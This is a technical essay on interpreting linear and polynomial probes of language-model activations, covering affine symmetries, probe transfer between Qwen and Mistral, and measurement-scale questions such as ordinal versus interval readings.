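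The linear result is older than Lee and Kondor's paper. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) credit it to several earlier papers and point out that language models easily meet the spanning condition for token weights, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer coordinates. Lee and Kondor mainly add a conclusion about probes.

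### Readout classes that can follow

A class of readouts is closed under affine changes of coordinates if, whenever it contains f(h), it also contains f(Ah + c) for every invertible A and every c. To keep readouts shallow, Lee and Kondor also require the class to be a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning the set of all weighted sums of some finite list of functions. They prove that, apart from the class containing only the zero function, the only classes of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree. Degree 0 gives the constants, degree 1 the affine readouts and degree 2 the full quadratics.

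An activation with a single coordinate h shows why shifts and rescalings rule out so many families of functions. Shifting h turns any weighted sum of sin h and cos h into another such sum, but doubling h does not, because sin 2h isn't a weighted sum of the two. Shifting h only multiplies eʰ by a constant, but rescaling h produces e²ʰ, e³ʰ and so on, and no finite list of functions covers them all. Rescaling h turns a multiple of h² into another multiple of h², but shifting h by 1 turns h² into h² + 2h + 1, which includes lower-degree terms.

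The general proof uses the same steps. If a class can follow shifts, then for each f in it, it also contains (f(h + t) − f(h))/t for every nonzero t. Because the class is finite-dimensional, it also contains the limit as t → 0, which is the derivative. Any finite-dimensional class closed under differentiation consists of polynomials multiplied by exponentials (counting sines and cosines as exponentials). Rescaling then rules out the exponential factors. Mixing the coordinates turns one term of the highest degree into all the others. For example, h₁² becomes (h₁ + h₂)², which produces h₁h₂. Differentiating these terms gives the lower degrees.

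The theorem excludes some popular shortcuts, such as keeping only the 50 most useful products in a quadratic when using all of them is impractical. Lee and Kondor fitted the full quadratic and a 50-product version to a synthetic quadratic target with 64 coordinates, then applied 20 random affine changes of coordinates. They could recompute the full quadratic's coefficients to reproduce its original scores with an error of about one part in a hundred billion. The readout restricted to its original 50 products fell to an R² of −18.3, far worse than always guessing the average.

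The strictly linear class also fails, because a shift turns w·h into w·h plus a constant. But this matters only where shifts are a symmetry. In the models that Nielsen and colleagues study, including GPT-2, shifting the final activations changes the scores of different tokens by different amounts, and the output heads have no constant terms that could compensate. For these models, strictly linear readouts can be adjusted for every change to the representation that preserves the outputs.

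A more serious difficulty is that symmetry alone doesn't select polynomials. A neural-network readout with 100 hidden units computes v·σ(Wh + b) + k. Replacing h with Ah + c gives v·σ(WAh + Wc + b) + k, which is another network with 100 hidden units, so this class is closed under every affine change of coordinates. Only the requirement that the readouts form a linear space excludes it, because the sum of two such networks may need 200 units. The readout that did best in Lee and Kondor's experiments fails the same requirement. It multiplies two affine functions of h and adds a third, and the sum of two such readouts usually contains two products. Lee and Kondor recommend it because it can follow changes of coordinates and has few weights to fit, but a small neural network would also qualify on those grounds.

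### What degree 2 adds

Lee and Kondor tested higher degrees on subject–verb agreement in three small Pythia language models. They first trained 30 affine probes for grammatical categories such as singular, plural and past tense on annotated English sentences. They then scored both words of each subject–verb pair with every probe, which gave 60 numbers per pair. A final readout used these numbers to predict whether the subject and verb agreed. They agree if both are singular or both are plural, so this is the exclusive-or again, and a product should help. The table gives the AUROC of three final readouts.

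| Pythia model | Affine | Full quadratic | One product plus an affine part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160 million parameters | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 410 million parameters | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The single-product readout beats the affine readout by 16.8 to 20.0 points and the full quadratic by 7 to 9. The full quadratic has 1,830 features and was trained on only 4,000 pairs. Its AUROC on those pairs was at least 0.995, so it had overfitted. The single-product and full quadratic readouts both have degree 2, but the gap between them is about as large as the gap between the full quadratic and the affine readout.

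These gains show what a product can compute from the probe scores, but they are weak evidence of what Pythia represents. Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of every pair from different sentences so that the readout couldn't recognise individual sentences. The network therefore never processed the two words together and can't have computed whether they agreed. It supplied the number of each word, and the readout compared them. This is a sensible way to build a detector, but critics of powerful probes worry about readouts that do this kind of computation themselves.

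A similar limit applies to a test with sentences such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." Lee and Kondor read the truth of A, B and C with probes that had a perfect AUROC, then tested what degree a second readout needed to combine the scores. Degree 1 was enough for "A and B", the exclusive-or of A and B needed degree 2, and whether an odd number of the three were true needed degree 3. This held at all six layers tested in each of two Pythia models. But once the three scores are perfect, the degree depends only on the logic of the question, so the test couldn't have revealed a layer that had already computed the answer in some other direction.

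The symmetry argument doesn't determine which degree to use. Polynomials of high enough degree can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, so the theorem limits a readout only after someone has fixed the degree. Lee and Kondor advise using the lowest degree that suits the concept. An affine readout of the smallest Pythia's activations distinguished singular from plural words with a balanced accuracy of 91.9 per cent, and a full quadratic with 131,841 coefficients reached 91.7. For combinations of three grammatical properties, degree 3 improved on degree 2 by at most 0.1 points.

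An affine readout can also do well when the concept is a product. In a synthetic test, the activations encoded a rectangle's width and height, and an affine readout predicted its area with an R² of 0.853. The highest possible R² for an affine readout is 6/7, or about 0.857, when both sides are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A researcher who tried only an affine readout might attribute the unexplained variance to noise.

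### Moving a readout between models

If a linear map relates the activations of different models, a readout trained on one model should be usable on another. Lee and Kondor point out that this doesn't require all of the activations to match. For example, if every readout in a set ignores h₃, the models may differ in that coordinate by any amount. Lee and Kondor prove that when two sets of linear readouts, one per model, can express the same concepts on the same inputs, an invertible linear map connects the parts of activation space on which the readouts depend. This holds even if the two models' activations have different numbers of coordinates.

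They trained 11 probes on Alibaba's language model Qwen-2.5-7B and moved them to Mistral-7B, a language model from the company Mistral. They ran about 21,000 different unlabelled texts through both models and fitted a linear map between the models' activations three-quarters of the way through each network. They used no labels for Mistral's activations. As a control, they did the same with a Qwen network with random weights.

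| Concept | AUROC in Qwen | Moved to Mistral | Moved to random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Content needing moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

The sentiment result is the most persuasive. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs reaches 0.834 on sentiment, so the probe must have carried over something less superficial. On jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), the same classifier reaches 0.981, well above the transferred probe. The probes still had some practical use. When Lee and Kondor used them to choose among eight sampled answers to each prompt, the share of harmful prompts that Mistral complied with fell from 73.8 to 58.4 per cent.

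Mapping the whole activation worked just as well for concepts in the set of probes and much better for others. In a separate test with eight probes, none of them for privacy violations, Lee and Kondor moved a privacy probe to Mistral. Its AUROC was 0.929 with the full map and 0.677 with the map restricted to directions that the eight probes use. They count the drop as an advantage, because users can tell from it that the set doesn't cover privacy. But the 0.929 is more interesting for the question of whether different networks share a linear structure.

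The fitted map also depended on the texts used to fit it. When Lee and Kondor fitted a map from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen to a smaller one using only film reviews, sentiment transferred with an AUROC of 0.966 but toxicity with only 0.596. If one linear map related the two models exactly, fitting on any texts that used every dimension would recover it. Either film reviews leave some dimensions almost unused or the relation is only roughly linear, and the experiment can't tell us which.

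### The fitting method matters too

If a class of readouts is closed under affine changes of coordinates, it contains a matching readout in the new coordinates, but a given training procedure may not find it. One of the simplest ways to fit a linear readout is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and use the difference as the weights. Suppose this difference is (2, 1), and within each group of examples the two coordinates are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. The score is then 2h₁ + h₂.

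If we stretch the second coordinate tenfold, so that h₂′ = 10h₂, and fit again, the averages differ by (2, 10) and the new score is 2h₁′ + 10h₂′, which is 2h₁ + 100h₂ in the old coordinates. The network may be unchanged apart from compensating weights in the next layer, but the readout now depends almost entirely on the second coordinate. It ranks the activation (0, 1) above (1, 0), reversing the original order. If the activations are normally distributed within each class, the AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.77.

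Correcting for the covariance, the table of variances and correlations within the classes, solves the problem. In the stretched coordinates the variances are 1 and 100, so dividing each difference by its variance gives weights of 2 and 0.1. The score 2h₁′ + 0.1h₂′ equals the original 2h₁ + h₂. The same holds for every invertible linear map A. If δ is the difference between the averages and Σ is the covariance, the corrected weights are Σ⁻¹δ. In the new coordinates they become (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Aδ, and applying them to Ah gives the old score because A cancels. The uncorrected score δᵀh becomes δᵀAᵀAh, and the two are equal for all δ and h only if A is a rotation or reflection.

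Martorell and Bianchi (2026) ran into this problem in *Don't Ask*. They wanted to compare language models' ratings of their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with probes for those states. For each probe, they had a model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad, and took the difference between the average activations. In Google's Gemma 3 models, where a single coordinate accounts for a large share of the variance, this difference separated happy from sad texts poorly, or even pointed the wrong way across whole ranges of layers. Dividing the difference in each coordinate by that coordinate's variance fixed the Gemma probes and the probe for interest in a Qwen model. The other probes didn't need this correction.

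Dividing each coordinate's difference in averages by its variance corrects for stretching coordinates but not for mixing them. In the example, replacing h₂ with h₁ + h₂ changes the differences to (2, 3) and the variances to 1 and 2, so the score becomes 3.5h₁ + 1.5h₂ instead of 2h₁ + h₂. The full correction would need the correlations between thousands of coordinates, which fewer than 50 answers can't determine.

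Researchers usually deal with such shortages by penalising large weights, which makes the result depend on the coordinates again. A weight of 1 on h₂ becomes 0.1 after the tenfold stretch, so the penalty on it is much smaller. Unpenalised least squares and logistic regression avoid this, because they minimise error over a class that contains the same scores in either coordinate system. Lee and Kondor tested how much their own procedures depend on coordinates by randomly changing the coordinates of Pythia activations 20 times and retraining the readouts each time. The standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.0008 for affine readouts, 0.0040 for full quadratics and 0.188 for a small neural network. All three classes contain the same scores after an affine change, so the differences come from fitting.

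### From symmetries to scale types

Identifiability results state how far data or behaviour determine a representation by listing the transformations they leave open. Uniqueness theorems in measurement theory have the same form. Lee and Kondor's affine maps are the many-dimensional counterpart of the transformations in Stevens's interval scale, though they don't make the comparison with measurement theory themselves. The table compares four kinds of transformation that an identifiability result might leave open. A, B, C and D are inputs.

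| Left open | Formula | Scale type of one coordinate | A claim that survives | A claim that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any invertible affine map | h′ = Gh + c | none | The step from A to B equals the step from C to D. | A is nearer to B than to C. |
| Rotation, reflection and shift | h′ = Qh + c | none | A is nearer to B than to C. | A exceeds B on some particular coordinate. |
| Reordering, rescaling and offsets | h′ᵢ = aᵢhⱼ + cᵢ | interval, up to reversal | On some coordinate, the gap from A to B is twice the gap from B to C. | A and B differ more on one coordinate than on another. |
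| Reordering and continuous invertible functions of each coordinate | h′ᵢ = φᵢ(hⱼ) | ordinal, up to reversal | On some coordinate, B lies between A and C. | On some coordinate, the gap from A to B is twice the gap from B to C. |

The last row holds because a continuous, invertible function of one real variable either preserves the order of all numbers or reverses it. If it rose in one place and fell in another, it would take some value twice and so wouldn't be invertible. Without continuity, an invertible function could shuffle the values arbitrarily, and only a nominal scale would remain.

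If the representation is fixed only up to an affine map, as in the first row, equations between word vectors such as king − queen = man − woman are meaningful, but the commonly used cosine similarity is not. For example, stretching the second coordinate tenfold widens the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 45 degrees to about 84.

These scale types apply to the coordinates, not to a trained readout, whose unit and zero come from the labels. But a researcher who treats one neuron's output as the amount of sentiment is using a coordinate as the measurement. Any transformation of that coordinate then recodes the result, and the table shows which conclusions still hold afterward.

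Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, call a representation statistically identifiable if retraining the model always reproduces it, up to some simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden factors that generated the data. A coordinate could therefore be included in the table because it reappears in every training run, even though researchers might not know what it measures.

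### Nearly identical outputs

Real models never match exactly, so Lee and Kondor give a second theorem for small differences. If the mean squared difference between the two models' scores is ε², some linear map predicts one model's activations from the other's with a mean squared error of at most ε²/σ², where σ is the smallest factor by which the output head stretches any direction. If the head barely responds to some direction, the activations may differ greatly along that direction.

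This theorem requires similar scores, not just similar probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' output probabilities can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, while no linear map comes close to connecting their activations. In their construction, all the token weights have the same length, and every activation points closest to the weights of the right answer. The second model uses the same arrangement with the answers swapped. As the weights grow longer, both models become almost certain of the right answer, so their disagreement about the wrong ones hardly affects the probabilities.

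A small example has four answers and two coordinates. Each activation has length 1 and points in the same direction as the correct answer's weight vector, which has length 10.

| Right answer | Activation in model 1 | Activation in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| car | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| lorry | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Both models give the right answer a score of 10, two wrong answers a score of 0 and the remaining one −10. Each assigns the right answer a probability above 99.9 per cent, and the divergence between their output distributions is about 0.0005. But no affine map turns one set of activations into the other. In model 1, the activations for cat and car add up to the same vector as those for dog and lorry. Any affine map would preserve this equality, but it doesn't hold in model 2.

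Suppose we want to read whether the answer is an animal or a vehicle. In model 1, the affine readout h₁ + h₂ returns 1 for both animals and −1 for both vehicles. In model 2, the average activation is (0, 0) for both animals and vehicles, so no affine readout beats a constant guess, but the quadratic h₁² − h₂² separates them perfectly. The same concept therefore has degree 1 in model 1 and degree 2 in model 2, even though the models are almost indistinguishable from outside. They can be told apart by the scores they give to wrong answers, so Nielsen and colleagues propose a distance based on log-probabilities and prove that models close in that distance have similar representations.

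Training doesn't always avoid such arrangements. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, and found that some performed similarly well but had clearly dissimilar representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations. That gives some reason to hope that large language models do too, but a trend in synthetic data is weak evidence about them.

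### Before the final layer

Most of Lee and Kondor's experiments on real models use inner layers, where their theorem about output heads doesn't apply. The Pythia probes, for example, read mostly from the middle of the network. If we extend the thought experiment to a middle layer, everything after that layer is a nonlinear function, and sufficiently flexible later layers could undo any continuous invertible change g. A readout class would then have to be closed under all such changes. Cubing every coordinate is one of them, and it triples a polynomial's degree. Among the classes in the classification theorem, the only one that meets this requirement is the constants, which can't read anything.

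The solution is to consider only the changes that a particular architecture can undo, which vary across the network. In many transformers, the normalisation before each layer divides the activation by its root-mean-square size. Rotation doesn't change this size, so the weights can compensate for any rotation, but they can't compensate in the same way for stretching one coordinate. If rotations are the only symmetry, non-polynomial readouts such as the length of h pass the test, and so does the plain difference of means.

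The same division creates an additional symmetry just before the output head. Multiplying an input's activation by a positive number has no effect after the division. In this case, which an appendix by Lee and Kondor covers, two models with the same outputs satisfy h* = rGh, where the positive number r can differ between inputs. Because r varies, even the order of the readings w·h can differ between the models. Only their sign is preserved, which is enough for a yes-or-no classification.

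Nelson and colleagues offer a more hopeful result for inner layers. If training always leads to the same outputs, an inner layer's activations are the same in every run up to a rotation, reflection and shift, plus an error. The error depends on how much the later layers distort small distances. If those layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the error is at most a constant times √(2L + L²). This quantity grows quickly at first, reaching 0.14 at a distortion of 1 per cent. An image classifier that maps thousands of different cat photographs to nearly the same output distorts distances far more than that, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test.

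They also show that independent component analysis, which finds directions along which the activations vary as independently of one another as possible, can remove most of the remaining freedom. If the activations are first rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, the method can leave only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined, again with some error. This allows claims about single coordinates that an affine symmetry would rule out.

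A network may single out coordinates within a layer. One can reorder hidden units that replace negative sums with 0, or rescale them as before, but mixing the outputs of two such units generally gives values that no layer of this kind would produce. Readouts that use at most three units therefore form a class that is stable under the available symmetries, reordering and rescaling, although the affine test rejects it. Whether individual units correspond to concepts that people would recognise is a separate, empirical question, but if they do, a readout that ignores the difference between one unit and a mixture of many discards a distinction that the network fixes.

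Lee and Kondor accept that inner layers may have other symmetries, which could justify other readout classes. Their transfer experiments suggest that affine maps are still a good approximation in the later part of a network. Probes moved from Qwen's last layer to each of four layers in Mistral reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, averaged over the five concepts. Probes from a layer a quarter of the way through Qwen reached only 0.59 to 0.63. Early layers may be less alike across models, or they may hold less information about toxicity and jailbreaking.

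## The case for claiming only order

The arguments for affine readouts and for readouts that follow a representation's symmetries both restrict the readout f, but a researcher who accepts either one still has to decide what the resulting numbers mean. Suppose a truth readout returns 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for three statements. The order is clear, but fitting a probe doesn't guarantee that the two equal gaps match equal gaps in anything else. A cautious policy is to treat every graded readout as an ordinal scale until someone shows it is more than that. The best argument for this policy comes from research on human memory.

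### Forgetting rates and probe scores

The memory argument that Mayo-Wilson retells comes from Loftus's *On interpretation of interactions* (1978). Nobody can observe memory strength directly, and Loftus assumed only that stronger memories lead to more frequent recall. Suppose that between 5 and 20 seconds after learning, recall falls from 95 to 85 per cent in a practised group and from 70 to 50 per cent in an unpractised one. We can then conclude that the practised group has stronger memories and that memories weaken in both groups, but not that the unpractised group forgets faster.

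Suppose memory strengths of 50, 70 and 85 units produce recall rates of 50, 70 and 85 per cent, but the strength that produces 95 per cent is unknown. If it is 95 units, the practised group loses 10 units and the unpractised group loses 20. If it is 105, both groups lose 20. If it is 125, the practised group loses 40 and forgets twice as fast as the unpractised group. All three curves relating strength to recall fit the data equally well. The last two flatten near the top, which is plausible because recall can't exceed 100 per cent.

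Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. They also surveyed psychologists, textbooks and journal articles, and found that the field was still largely unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus described it.

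The same argument applies to any claim that a readout's score rose more in one place than in another. Logistic regression is a clear example because it gives both an affine score and a probability. Suppose someone fine-tunes a language model and applies the same truth probe to its activations before and after, using statements about medicine and sport.

| Topic | Probability before | Probability after | Rise in probability | Rise in affine score |
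|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Sport | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 1.69 |

Fine-tuning had more than twice as much effect on medicine as on sport when measured in probabilities, but twice as much effect on sport as on medicine when measured in affine scores. The activations and the probe are the same in both cases, and researchers routinely report either number.

Some comparisons of rises survive every increasing recoding. If statements about history went from 0.40 to 0.75, that range contains the range for medicine, so history rose more under any such recoding. The comparison also survives if one topic rises while the other falls. Loftus calls these cases crossover interactions, and they are the only differences between two changes that one can interpret when the curve could be any increasing function. If both topics rise and neither range contains the other, some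 increasing recoding will reverse the comparison.

Recoding an ordinal scale can also change how averages compare. Suppose three minerals have hardness 2, 3 and 4, and three others all have hardness 3. Both groups average 3, but if we recode each hardness x as 2ˣ, the averages become 9.3 and 8. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, states the condition under which one group's average is higher under every increasing recoding. At each possible threshold, the share of that group above the threshold must be at least as large as the other group's, and larger at one threshold or more. This is called first-order stochastic dominance. A probe can have an AUROC well above one half even if its scores for the two classes don't meet this condition.

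Researchers can also test a conclusion by recoding the data many times. *BeliefScope* (2026), which compares the effects of evidence and pressure on language models' answers, reran one comparison under 99 codings of a three-category response and 5,000 increasing codings of a five-category one. The estimated difference stayed positive under every coding for both models tested. When the conclusion concerns a difference between two averages, researchers can check each cut-off between categories instead. Five ordered categories have four cut-offs, and every increasing coding is a constant plus a positively weighted sum of four yes-or-no variables, each recording whether a response falls above one cut-off. If the difference is positive at all four cut-offs, it is positive under every increasing coding.

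Larroulet Philippi argues that many scales lie between ordinal and interval, because researchers often know something about the gaps without knowing that they are equal. A scientist may be sure, for example, that no gap on a scale is three times as large as another. Loftus showed that more conclusions hold if one knows which way the curve relating scores to the measured quantity bends. Knowing this could help us interpret readouts of numbers. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that language models compress larger numbers, somewhat as people seem to. If a readout compresses them too, and two large numbers are 2 apart on it while two small numbers are 1 apart, then the large numbers differ more, whatever the exact curve.

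Even a claim about order needs evidence. Training and testing a truth probe on statements labelled true or false shows that true statements tend to score above false ones. It doesn't show that a true statement scoring 0.95 ranks meaningfully above another true one scoring 0.85, because both have the same label.

### Moving Karl Popper's birthday

Birth years should be an easier case, since the calendar supplies both an order and equal units. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 when 1,000 well-known people were born and recorded its activations. They then used partial least squares, a regression method that finds a few directions along which the activations vary together with the answers. Seven directions were enough to predict the years with an R² of 0.91.

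To test whether the model used these directions, they added multiples of one direction at a time to its activations while it answered a question about the year the philosopher Karl Popper was born. The unedited model correctly answered 1902. The table gives some of the edited model's answers for two of the directions, with distances scaled so that 1 is the furthest they moved the activations.

| Distance moved | Top direction | Fifth direction |
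|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1882 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.7 | 1619 | 1880 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

Along the top direction, the first two steps of 0.1 changed nothing, the next added 27 years and the next added 3. In the other direction, one step moved the answer for Popper's birth year back 264 years, and a later step moved it forward 269. Yet the Spearman correlation between distance and answer, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was 0.91. For the fifth direction it was 0.98, and the answers never moved the wrong way, although one step still skipped 44 years. Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so even a high value is not evidence that equal steps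 change the answer by equal amounts.

The model's answers about the population of the German town of Zittau were even more uneven. The first step raised the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and later steps took it to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, again with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui concluded that the activation space was apparently monotonic in this direction but not linear. The correlation was lower when averaged over 100 people or places that the regression hadn't seen, at 0.84 for birth years and 0.65 for population.

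These jumps don't prove that the network spaces birth years unevenly. The remaining layers still have to turn the edited activation into particular words, and Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the answers are biased toward numbers common in the training data, such as the population of China. The experiment is good evidence for an approximate order, but it doesn't establish the spacing. The R² of 0.91 doesn't establish it either, even though the regression predicted calendar years and not just ranks, because a regression that combines several directions can produce equal gaps that no single direction has.

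### One set of activations, four codings

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies how language models keep track of what goes with what. One of its texts describes a boot, a radio and a chair, and names four countries related to each, including the one that makes it and the one that bans it. The paper numbers the objects 1 to 3 and the relations 1 to 4, in the order the text introduces them. In a Llama and a Qwen model, partial least squares recovered both numbers almost perfectly from the activations at the countries' names.

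Dai and colleagues then replaced the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 with 1, 3, 9, 27, then with 1, 4.64, 21.54, 100, and finally with 1, 5, 30, 100. The same method predicted every version successfully, and it predicted the original integers only slightly better. They conclude that the activations encode the order of the objects and relations, not their exact numbers.

This makes a strong case against an interval claim. If the gap between relations 3 and 4 can equal the gap between 1 and 2 in one readout and be nine times as large in another, we can't learn from either readout how the network spaces the relations. But the result isn't yet evidence of order, as a short calculation shows.

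Take k classes, and let μ₁, …, μₖ be their average activations. We want an affine readout that gives class i the number yᵢ on average:

w·μᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i.

Subtracting the equation for class 1 from the others leaves k − 1 equations, w·(μᵢ − μ₁) = yᵢ − y₁. If the means are in general position, meaning that the k − 1 differences μᵢ − μ₁ are linearly independent, these equations have a solution w for any yᵢ, and the class 1 equation then gives b. Linear independence requires only k − 1 dimensions, so four classes need three, and an activation has thousands. The yᵢ could be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 9, 27 or any other four numbers.

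Now suppose all the means lie on one line, so that μᵢ = m + tᵢu for some point m, direction u and positions tᵢ. The readout gives class i the number

w·μᵢ + b = (w·u)tᵢ + (w·m + b),

which is a constant times tᵢ plus another constant. Whatever w and b are, the only codings that an affine readout can reproduce exactly are affine recodings of the positions. This is the freedom of an interval scale, apart from the possibility of reversal. If the means instead span m dimensions, the readout has m + 1 free numbers with which to fit k labels.

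The next table applies this to four equally common classes. It gives the best possible R² when activations don't vary within a class. In the middle case, the means lie on a parabola, at (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 16).

| Numbers given to the classes | Equal steps on a line | On the parabola | General position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 9, 27 | 0.840 | 0.992 | 1 |
| 1, 4.64, 21.54, 100 | 0.765 | 0.982 | 1 |
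| 1, 5, 30, 100 | 0.823 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Increasing codings are highly correlated with one another, so a readout can predict any of them fairly well even when the class means are evenly spaced on a line. For four such classes, R² stays above 0.6 under every strictly increasing coding. Comparing R² with its value under the integer coding is more informative. With evenly spaced means, R² would fall from 1 to 0.84 or 0.765, which is hardly slight, so the four relations probably don't lie on one evenly spaced line. That leaves the last two columns, which the three recodings that Dai and colleagues used barely distinguish.

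The last row tests whether order constrains the readout. It gives all examples of a relation the same number, but assigns 2, 4, 1 and 3 to relations 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively. If an affine readout predicts these numbers as well as it predicts 1, 2, 3 and 4, its success does not depend on order. If it predicts increasing codings but not this one, order does constrain it.

Dai and colleagues describe no control of this kind alongside their recodings. They did train on random indices, but if the numbers vary randomly from one example to the next, no readout can learn them, wherever the class means lie. Their plots show the classes in sequence along two directions. This is some evidence of order, but the method used the ordered integers to choose those directions, and means in general position always have a direction along which they appear in any given order. An out-of-order relabelling would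 take little extra work and should be routine in studies that claim to find ordinal structure.

### What would earn an interval claim

The derivation gives a reason to look at the class means before fitting anything to the labels. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, did this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without using the numbers assigned to the classes. In two Gemma models and a Qwen model, the means for bracket nesting depth and for table columns lay close to one line in the middle and later layers, with more than 90 per cent of their variance along one direction. The means for the size of a number, measured in digits, needed four or five directions and showed no clear order along them. Yet an affine readout predicted that size on new text with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69, depending on the model.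 A researcher who saw only the readout's score might have wrongly inferred that these means also lay in order along a line.

Points can lie near a line without being evenly spaced along it. In the smaller Gemma model, the mean activation for tokens outside all brackets pointed in a different direction from the means for depths 2 to 10, which were almost parallel to one another. Much of the variance along the line may therefore reflect only whether a token is inside any brackets.

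A stricter test leaves out a whole class. Suppose we fit a readout to classes 1, 2 and 4 and apply it to class 3. If the class means are evenly spaced on a line, the readout returns 3 on average. If they are in general position, the other three classes do not constrain the result. Repeating the test with other codings shows which coding fits the geometry best. If we coded the same three classes as 1, 3 and 27, a least-squares readout on the evenly spaced line would give class 3 about 16.4 instead of its code, 9. For birth years, one could fit the readout to people born before 1850 or after 1950 and test it on those born in between.

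The range of values matters too, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch. Some researchers find that language models space numbers evenly, while others find that the spacing is logarithmic, with 10, 100 and 1,000 equally far apart. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that a logarithmic arrangement explains both findings, because it is straight enough locally for linear probes to succeed. Simple arithmetic supports this. For numbers spread evenly between 100 and 200, a straight line accounts for 99 per cent of the variance in their logarithms, compared with 77 per cent between 1 and 1,000. Most famous people were born within a few centuries of one another, and over that range an affine readout fits a year and its logarithm almost equally well.

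Some researchers choose the recoding in advance. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) fits an affine readout to the base-2 logarithm of each number. If the readout is accurate, a gap of 1 in its output corresponds to a doubling, so equal gaps correspond to equal ratios between numbers. In a readout fitted to the numbers themselves, equal gaps correspond to equal differences. Both are sensible ways to predict a number, but choosing one doesn't show which scale the network uses.

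No calendar or number supplies units for sentiment or truth, but additive conjoint measurement, which mathematical psychologists developed in the 1960s, can derive an interval scale from order alone. According to Hand, the basic requirement is that two attributes jointly determine a third without interacting, so that some recoding of the third equals the sum of a number for each of the other two. The following readings are invented for a sentiment readout applied to restaurant reviews, each with one remark about the food and one about the service.

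| | Fine food | Good food | Superb food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow service | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Fair service | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Quick service | 4 | 9 | 16 |

In the top row, the step from good to superb food looks three times as large as the step from fine to good. We can compare the steps without relying on these gaps by finding equal readings. Good food with slow service has the same reading as fine food with fair service, so improving the food from fine to good has the same effect as improving the service from slow to fair. Superb food with slow service has the same reading as good food with fair service, so improving the food from good to superb also has that effect. The two steps in food are therefore equal. This comparison uses only which readings are equal, and any increasing recoding preserves that. One such recoding, taking the square root of every reading, turns the top row into 0, 1, 2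 and makes the whole table additive.

The method works as a test because it can also fail. In an example from Loftus, good food with quick service reads 0.70 and superb food with fair service reads 0.65, while fine food with fair service reads 0.45 and good food with slow service reads 0.35. If the contributions of food and service add up, we can add these two comparisons and cancel good food and fair service, which appear on both sides. Fine food with quick service should then read higher than superb food with slow service. In Loftus's failing example, the readings are 0.50 and 0.55, so no increasing recoding can make the table additive. Loftus calls the violated condition double cancellation.

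Passing the test on only nine combinations proves little. A unique interval scale also requires the remarks to vary finely enough that a change in one attribute can always balance a change in the other. Real readings are noisy, so exact ties are rare. But a researcher can easily generate thousands of such reviews, which psychologists can't do with human subjects. If the readings are additive without recoding, the differences between them measure how much each remark contributes to the score. That would be good evidence for an interval scale, much better than high accuracy on reviews labelled positive or negative.

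### Equal spacing without distances

A network might also arrange things evenly because of how it learns. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained small transformers to compare items from a hidden ranking. They saw only neighbouring pairs, such as the fourth item and the fifth, and Singh then tested them on pairs further apart. He also proved a proposition about the best arrangement under simplified conditions. Each item i has a learned vector, its embedding, and a fixed weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates gives a score sᵢ. Neighbours' scores must differ by at least a margin γ. Among all the arrangements that satisfy this, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the one with the smallest total squared length. The proposition identifies this arrangement as a straight line with equal steps:

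sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2), for i = 0, …, N − 1.

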